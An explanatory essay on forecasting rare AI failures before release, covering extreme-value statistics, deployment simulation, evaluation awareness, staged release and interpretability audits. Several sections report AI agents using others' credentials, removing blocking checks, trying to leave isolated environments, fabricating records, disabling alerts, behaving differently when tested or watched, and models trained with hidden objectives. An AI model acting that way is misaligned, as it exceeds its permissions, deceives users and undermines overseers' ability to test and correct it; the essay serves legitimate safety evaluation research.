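A model with a clean test record may have come much closer to failing some tests than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures that haven't happened. For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, without waiting for the model to produce the text.

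They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit the line

log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

where ψ(n) is the score that only one prompt in n reaches, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the line gives the score of the worst prompt in a much larger number. It implies that every tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by the same factor. In the table, the first two rows are invented measurements and the rest follow from the line.

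| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million | 1 in 79 |

The forecast is that 10 million prompts from customers will include one that produces the harmful behaviour about once in 79 attempts, even though the worst of the 1,000 test prompts looks harmless.

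Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the last two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

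The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so in 72%. A safety team would rather overestimate risk than underestimate it, so the lower rate is an advantage.

Jones and colleagues also forecast propensities. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions that each included a bad answer, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in more open-ended settings.

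The method assumes that customers' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail to follow the line. The researchers tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 tests to 10 million uses is a ten-thousandfold increase, so the last row of the table is outside the range they tested.

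Newer methods can estimate the probability of rare events with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweighting the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and so on, four steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long output. But they generated their prompts by a mathematical rule, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. With better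 sampling, a developer needs fewer tests but still has to know what customers will ask.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to test models on a realistic mix of situations by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply, and had the new model write one instead. An automated grader then counted how often the new replies fell into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the rates of misbehaviour after release. For earlier models, they made retrospective forecasts.

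OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the rates its simulation predicted. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only categories that both methods could forecast.

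These are good results for a propensity forecast, but for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, so a developer would mainly use it to spot changes.

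The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find out why, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the users were now the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They found this source of error without any account of the network's internals.

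OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 10 million messages would contain 50 cases. The old conversations can also become unrepresentative when a new model has new tools or attracts different users.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

No test set covers every situation in which a released model will be used, so developers have to generalise from the situations they tested. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes measuring how well they do this. A regulator would look at a developer's test results and build a different set of tests for the same kind of task. The developer would get a detailed description of the new tests, but couldn't run them, and would predict whether the model would succeed on each one. The regulator would then run the tests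 and score the predictions.

If yes and no answers are equally common and the developer gets only 50 of 100 questions right, its predictions are no better than coin tosses. The regulator could then require more testing, closer monitoring or a delay. But if the model behaves well in 95 of the 100 new tests, a developer can score 95% by always predicting good behaviour, without understanding anything, so its score needs a fair comparison. Chan suggests comparing developers with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute.

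A developer could also game the scoring by always predicting the worst, if the regulator punishes underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates. Chan therefore suggests grading the reasoning as well, or penalising consistent overestimates. He also raises the more basic objection that the developer could just run the additional tests and skip the predictions. That would be enough if the new tests covered everything that matters, but if they don't, a record of good predictions is some evidence about untested situations.

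Such a record would have been useful in 2026, when AI agents took several kinds of unauthorised action. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes measuring alignment with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the audits found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* mentions another incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to get information about the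 test itself.

It is hard to say whether earlier tests had predicted any of this, because a test result isn't a prediction until someone states what it implies for other situations. Infobae also describes an agent that switched off security alerts because it misinterpreted a user's request not to send Slack messages as covering them. A low score on a deception test would have given little warning of that, since the agent wasn't deceiving anyone. Some tests did give a general warning. When OpenAI simulated its own staff using GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

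Several of these actions got around an obstacle. An agent that always has the permissions and data it needs has no reason to use someone else's credentials, so tests it can complete by permitted means reveal little about what it does when it can't. Evaluators could set up tests with such obstacles and, before running them, record how often they expect unauthorised actions. If they predict a rate of 1 in 10,000 and observe 1 in 50, the developer should also distrust their forecast of the rate after release.

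Outsiders have begun to examine some of these tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI to assess how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call the capability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Whether a system acts on that recognition depends on its propensities.

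Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them which were which. The models' AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest version did best.

These figures depend on how the researchers question the models and which transcripts they use. In one experiment, every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other companies' models, so a different mix of transcripts could change the ranking. Asking a model whether a transcript is a test also doesn't show whether it would have noticed unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly.

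Williams and colleagues got a more extreme result with OpenAI's data. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compare two versions of an open model. The only difference is that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful answers. The rate was roughly twice as high in the version trained for longer.

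Newer models aren't always more likely to say that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, notes that a lack of such statements isn't evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

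Whether a model recognises a test matters for a forecast only if recognition changes its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after it noticed a test, according to its developer's report, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. But recognition can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. All six did so less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

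The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, and what they thought the test was for seems to have mattered most. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match the test and real cases only roughly. Still, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its test results.

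Other experiments found effects of different sizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing such statements in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which this had at most small effects on open models' answers.

### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

With rare failures, the developer can always tighten the bound by running more tests. This doesn't work if the system recognises them. Compare an aligned system, which never misbehaves, with a conditional one, which behaves well only when it recognises a test. By Bayes' rule,

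P(conditional | clean tests) / P(aligned | clean tests) = [P(conditional) / P(aligned)] · [P(clean tests | conditional) / P(clean tests | aligned)]

If the conditional system recognises every test, both systems are certain to pass, so the last factor is 1. Someone who put the chance of a conditional system at 5% before testing should still put it at 5% after 10,000 or 10 million clean tests. The maintenance agent's logs had the same weakness, since they covered only times when a supervisor was present. Economic forecasters ran into a related problem when workers and firms reacted to policy.

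Suppose instead that the conditional system fails to recognise a share q of the tests and misbehaves in a share m of those. After N clean tests, the last factor is

(1 − q · m)^N

With q = 1% and m = 10%, 3,000 clean tests reduce this factor to about 0.05, and the 5% suspicion falls to about 0.3%. With q = 0.01%, the same 3,000 tests leave the suspicion at almost 5%, and the developer would need about 300,000 to get the same reassurance. The reassurance depends on how many tests the system mistakes for real use, so even a large test suite can provide little if the model recognises almost every test.

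A developer can try to raise q by making tests more realistic, collect evidence from real use instead, or look inside the network for signs that it recognises the tests.

### Realistic tests, monitoring and staged release

Replaying real conversations is the best-supported way to make tests realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to test this way, because replaying an agent's work means imitating the files, programs and websites it would have used. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the responses of these tools. When they gave this model the original records and a copy of the code, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the records and code, it did so 11.6% of the time.

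Ordinary conversations, however, rarely contain an opportunity to do serious damage, so evaluators learn little from replaying them about how a system would use one. Evaluators can't offer a real opportunity either, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict. They have to simulate one, and the more unusual the opportunity, the harder it is to simulate convincingly. Even an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to an OpenAI warning reported by Infobae.

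Monitoring records what the system does for real users, so it does not have to imitate real use. It can also show that a forecast was wrong, as it did with calculator hacking. But it detects failures only as they happen or afterwards, and it may miss some. OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss more if models began to reason less openly. According to Business Standard, Anthropic considers it possible that models understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe. If so, monitored use would have some of the same weakness as a test.

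In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. After N uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, the developer should be prepared for up to 3/N × 10N = 30 failures, whether N is 1,000 or 1 million. If the next stage has only as many uses as all the previous stages combined, the figure is 3. Smaller steps therefore limit the damage, provided someone notices the failures and later users resemble the early ones. However small the steps, a staged release is not safe if even one failure would be intolerable.

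### How far today's systems adapt to tests

Some researchers doubt that current systems could deliberately keep behaving differently in tests than in use. According to Transformer, Anthropic suspected a more harmless process in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which recognising a test simply makes the model focus more on its ethical principles. When researchers suppressed signs of this recognition inside the network, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

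Models also often misjudge what evaluators want. OpenAI says a model may correctly recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that it will be rewarded for following them. A system that makes this mistake can't reliably pass by pretending. This is a good reason to think that models are not faking all of today's clean test results, and it makes it reasonable to assign a small prior probability to a conditional system.

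A difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use doesn't have to be deliberate to make a forecast wrong. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* on an experiment in which researchers gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. They told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Compliance differed between the two conditions by 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the models were small and fairly old, so the figures don't transfer directly to frontier systems. But a developer that measured compliance only under monitoring could have been wrong by up to 50 points about unmonitored use, whatever the reason for the difference.

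## What interpretability adds to behavioural evidence

A developer that suspects its model recognises tests won't learn much from running more of them, so it may want to look inside the network. It can read and change every number the network computes, which gives it an advantage over people who study brains. Supporters of interpretability hope this access will provide evidence that behaviour can't. Several experiments have compared interpretability methods with alternatives that are simpler or need fewer resources, and the alternatives have often performed better.

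### Four ways to look inside

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word as a list of numbers, called activations, and computes the next layer's activations from them. The four main interpretability methods all work with these activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. To find out whether a model distinguishes tests from real use, a researcher could collect transcripts of both, record the activations x for each, and fit

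P(test) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

where w holds one weight per activation, w · x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. If the probe does well on new transcripts, the activations contain information that separates tests from real use. That is only a correlation, since the model may never use the information. The probe may also have learned something else that usually goes with the label. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe for true sentences might really respond to whether experts widely believe them. They also mention a truth probe that researchers had trained on affirmative sentences and that failed on negated ones.

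A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + … + f_M · d_M

Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength, which is zero for most patterns at any moment. Researchers look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a name, such as "AI regulation". These names are interpretations, like the names researchers give to hidden factors in benchmark scores. The link between a named pattern, or feature, and the model's output is also only a correlation until someone changes the feature and observes what happens to the output.

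Attribution graphs show how features combine to produce one particular answer. Researchers build a replacement model, in which components called transcoders imitate parts of the original network with far fewer active units. They then calculate how much each feature s adds to a later feature t, which in simplified form is

contribution of s to t = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activity of s and w_st is the strength of its connection to t. The result is a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. Researchers have used such diagrams to study how Claude plans a rhyme. A graph describes the replacement model, so they still have to intervene on the original network to check that it works the same way.

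Activation steering is itself an intervention. While the model runs, researchers add a direction v to its activations:

x′ = x + c · v

Researchers often obtain a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting one. For example, they might subtract the activations for a prompt that looks like real use from those for a prompt that looks like a test. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the model's activations as it runs then pushes the model away from whatever distinguishes the test. If its behaviour changes, the push caused the change. But the vector includes every difference between the two prompts, so it may not represent test recognition alone.

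| Method | Result | Evidence of a cause | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one concept | None | One concept, usually at one layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of patterns | None without an intervention | Most activity at one layer, with errors |
| Attribution graph | The steps to one output | Only after checks on the original network | One prompt |
| Activation steering | A change in behaviour | Yes, for the change made | One direction, on the prompts tried |

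Published claims often go beyond these limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against inferring a cause from a probe alone or calling a circuit "the" circuit without testing alternatives. Four AI models rated up to 186 claims for the paper and classed 34% to 51% of them as stronger than the method allowed. The raters agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

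### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

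A linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

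The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidents in the data. The autoencoder did help them find such accidents, such as a closing bracket that was more common in one set of prompts than in the other. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such problems about as well. Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders because of these and other findings.

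Both the autoencoder and the probe that beat it read the network's internal states, although people sometimes cite this result against looking inside networks at all. The probe predicts without offering any concepts that people can understand. A developer can use it to screen requests without knowing why it works, as long as the developer keeps testing it on new jailbreaks.

The more ambitious hope is to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, which behavioural tests can't do. For this, a missing feature has to mean that the network doesn't have it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. If an autoencoder would reveal a dangerous skill 9% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers a 30% suspicion only to

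0.30 × 0.91 / (0.30 × 0.91 + 0.70) ≈ 28%

Behavioural tests with a 90% detection rate would lower it to 4%. Real networks may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data. We can't tell which, because nobody has a list of a real network's true features.

### Searching for planted objectives

Auditing games are a better test of what interpretability adds, because the organisers know the right answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one by Marks and colleagues. Their red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and to hide this objective. Teams of auditors who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data.

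Three of the four teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Interpretability was one of several methods used, and four teams are too few to work out how much it contributed. But the game shows that an outside auditor should ask for training data as well as access to the model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It finished each run by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the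 run as a success if any guess was right.

| Added tool | Works on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | Behaviour | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of a chat | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words for the model's answer | Behaviour | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The three successful behavioural tools used many varied inputs written by another AI model. Without that model's inputs, they did no better than ordinary chat.

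Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% with the tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This is discouraging because a developer would most want these tools for a model that is good at hiding something.

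In one case, a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. The agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 once it could see features about AI governance. With each of two behavioural tools, it detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the model secretly hard-coded answers to test cases, and the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent didn't connect these features to the hard-coding and asked general questions about coding. A skilled human might have understood the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may make better use of such tools.

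The comparison also favours behavioural methods in one respect, because all the planted behaviours appear in the model's answers if the auditor finds the right prompt. The same paper cites a game in which behavioural access alone wasn't enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. It also cites a study in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A developer can use this method because it has both versions of its own model.

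### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic used steering to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the existing tests stopped detecting misaligned behaviour. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more research to develop, were no better.

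This is the best case for adding interpretability to behavioural tests. Nobody had a full explanation of how the model recognised tests, but intervening on its internals produced evidence that more tests of the same kind could not have provided. The conditional system described earlier misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use. When it mistook only 1% of tests for real use, a developer needed about 3,000 clean tests to largely rule out such a system. If steering made it mistake half the tests for real use, about 60 clean tests would be enough, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

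The developer doesn't know what share of the tests the steered system mistakes for real use. A model may still recognise a test after it stops mentioning it. Steering may also cause misbehaviour unrelated to recognising tests, in which case the 8% partly measures damage to the model. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. The worry is realistic because in *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the auditing agent to pursue false leads.

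Researchers can check for damage by steering with random directions of the same size. If these also raise misbehaviour to 8%, the original result is weak evidence about evaluation awareness. A developer could also record the misbehaviour rates with and without steering before release, then see which is closer to the rate in monitored use. If the steered rate were repeatedly closer, the developer would have good reason to use it in forecasts, even without knowing how the model recognises tests.

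### Turning activations into words

Two methods from 2026 aim to read activations more directly. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model V turns an activation into a written description, and another, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the error

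‖x − R(V(x))‖²

small. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation hard to rebuild, so the pair has a reason to include it. The researchers report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used the method to audit models.

The descriptions are easy to read, but V is itself a black box and can add plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose the activation only encodes exam-style wording, but V's description includes the statement that the model believes it is being tested. That may be true, but anyone could have guessed it from the prompt. To check, a researcher could delete the statement, use R to turn the edited description back into activations, and run the model with them. If the model's behaviour changes in the predicted way, the description has captured something the model uses.

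The other method, the Jacobian lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which give the change in each output for a small change in each input. As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, the lens averages the effect of activations on the model's eventual outputs over many contexts. It thereby identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, including ones it never writes. Roughly,

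J = average over contexts of ∂(later output) / ∂(activation)

The lens provides more causal evidence than a probe because it measures effects on the output. Developers could use it to look for the concept of a test in a model whose answers never mention a test.

The lens covers only part of the network's activity. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the reportable part in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts people can report, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts their posture without their noticing. If a model hard-codes answers to tests through something more like a reflex, the lens might show nothing unusual. So although a suspicious reading is a good reason to investigate, a clean one is much weaker evidence of safety.

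### The dispute over mechanistic research

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for urgency in a 2025 essay, where he called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Commenters on *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* read him as saying that analyzing circuits could provide definitive evidence that a model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, and that this evidence would help to rally support for a response. If the research takes that long, it has to start well before anyone needs the results. But METR's time horizons have recently doubled several times a year, so developers will have to make many decisions before such a tool exists.

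In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that interpretability will probably never adequately explain frontier models. They describe a frontier model as a complex system, like a brain or the weather, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Its weights fill terabytes, but an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. Compressing the model that much discards unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

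Critics also point to interpretability's record. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A DeepMind team spent months on a 70-billion-parameter model and found a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task, but the components did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format.

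The argument about compression is convincing against promises to explain a whole network, but weaker against attempts to answer one question, such as whether a model uses signs of a test to decide how to act. The comparison with weather is also limited. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but ECMWF's physics-based system still calculates how air and heat move, which is a mechanistic explanation at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a similar approach for AI, called representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons. They disagree with Amodei much more about the level at which to study a network than about whether to look inside it.

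Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind were also disappointed by interpretability's record, but they kept working on internals. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on making them reconstruct activations more accurately, then found that they couldn't say what a smaller but still substantial error meant for any practical use. They have given up trying to reverse-engineer complete networks. They now choose problems that matter for safety, start with the simplest method, and measure success on a "proxy task", such as extracting a goal that other researchers have planted in a model.

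A critic of this approach replied that researchers do the extra work of studying a network's internals, then still have to beat behavioural methods that don't require it. They drop work that teaches them something about the network but doesn't raise a score. Leo Gao, who defends the ambitious programme, sees it as a long-term bet that deeper understanding will still apply when models change.

This reply matters more to people who fund research than to a developer with a release date. The developer should use whichever method works best on the nearest available test. Funders have to worry about models that don't resemble today's, and a method that works on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not work on those. Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious work might succeed and don't ask for it to stop. They also think a proxy task can measure understanding. For example, if refusals depend on a single direction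 in the activations, removing it should make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, which anyone with the weights can test.

### Evidence that persuades people to act

Ryan Greenblatt argues in the post on legible evidence that internal evidence alone probably won't persuade people to take expensive action. He imagines a tool that reports that an AI system's proposed action will have terrible consequences, although no human can see why. Even if the tool had good theoretical and experimental support, he doubts that the people in charge would withdraw a valuable model because of it. He expects the same response to suspicious readings from a deception probe.

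There may be good reason to hesitate before relying on a probe for deception, because most of its alarms can be false when deception is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and gives a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that 100 answers in a million are deceptive. It flags 90 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Someone has to investigate the flagged answers, mostly by looking at behaviour, before drawing any conclusion about the model.

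Greenblatt thinks internal methods are useful for finding behavioural evidence. A probe might lead investigators to a prompt on which the model does something plainly terrible. They would have to show that they hadn't searched too hard, since with enough effort they might make almost any model look bad. Internal evidence can also help explain behaviour people have already seen, for example by distinguishing sabotage from an accident. And it could trigger a commitment a company made in advance. This avoids much of the problem of persuasion, because the company decides what the evidence means before it has a reason to explain it away.

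One commenter objected that the post gives little evidence for its central claim and could have examined how people responded to past dangers, such as tobacco or ozone-depleting chemicals. Others suggested that decision-makers might defer to experts if the experts agreed, and noted that decision-makers have sometimes ignored alarming behaviour too. Greenblatt's claim also concerns only persuasion. A probe reading can be good evidence for a safety team that knows the probe's error rates, even if it wouldn't convince a board of directors.

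### Why an explanation needs behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede go further and argue that researchers can't tell what an internal pattern means without studying behaviour. Their main examples are attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. Suppose a model has an internal pattern for "the server is secure" that is active across many topics and influences its answers. The pattern could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call an acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose at hand. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell which one the model has, a researcher has to change the evidence and the stakes and see how the model behaves.

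Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and neuroscientists studied how the fish respond to interference by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that whole-body signals mostly carry communication, while prey affects a small area. When they applied signals to a small area instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

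The argument implies that behaviour has a role in interpreting a model's internals, but not that behaviour is sufficient. If the model recognises the researcher's changes as a test, it may behave differently, and the researcher then needs a way to detect or suppress that recognition. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural tests, and they acknowledge that models may change their behaviour when they detect that they are being observed.

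*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) sets out three requirements an explanation would have to meet before a developer could use it to evaluate a model. It must be falsifiable by experiment, reproducible on other runs and other kinds of input, and predictive of what the model will do under new conditions.

Their example is a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the program choose the masculine form. It might respond to doctors, which would make the program biased, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the training data, but they predict different results for a sentence about a female doctor, so the researchers need to test the program on such a sentence.

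Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these criteria. "Concept bottlenecks" are networks trained to pass their decisions through named concepts, and "attention" refers to maps that show which words a model gives weight to.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
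| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three criteria. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, not experimental results, and the "yes" for reproducibility seems generous because some probes fail on negated sentences. The criteria are still useful for judging a developer's explanation. A reviewer can ask which result would have refuted it, whether it held on different inputs, and what it predicted that nobody had yet observed.

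An explanation that predicts nothing new can't support one decision over another. If M is the explanation and a is an action, such as releasing the model, then an explanation without new predictions leaves

P(outcome | a, M) = P(outcome | a)

for every available action. The expected harm and benefit of each action stay the same, so the best choice does too.

If an explanation justifies more confidence that a model will behave well in untested situations, it changes the forecast for those situations, and the developer can test the new forecast by creating some of them. For example, if the explanation is that the maintenance agent asks permission because approval prevents damage, we would expect the agent to still ask when no supervisor is logged in.

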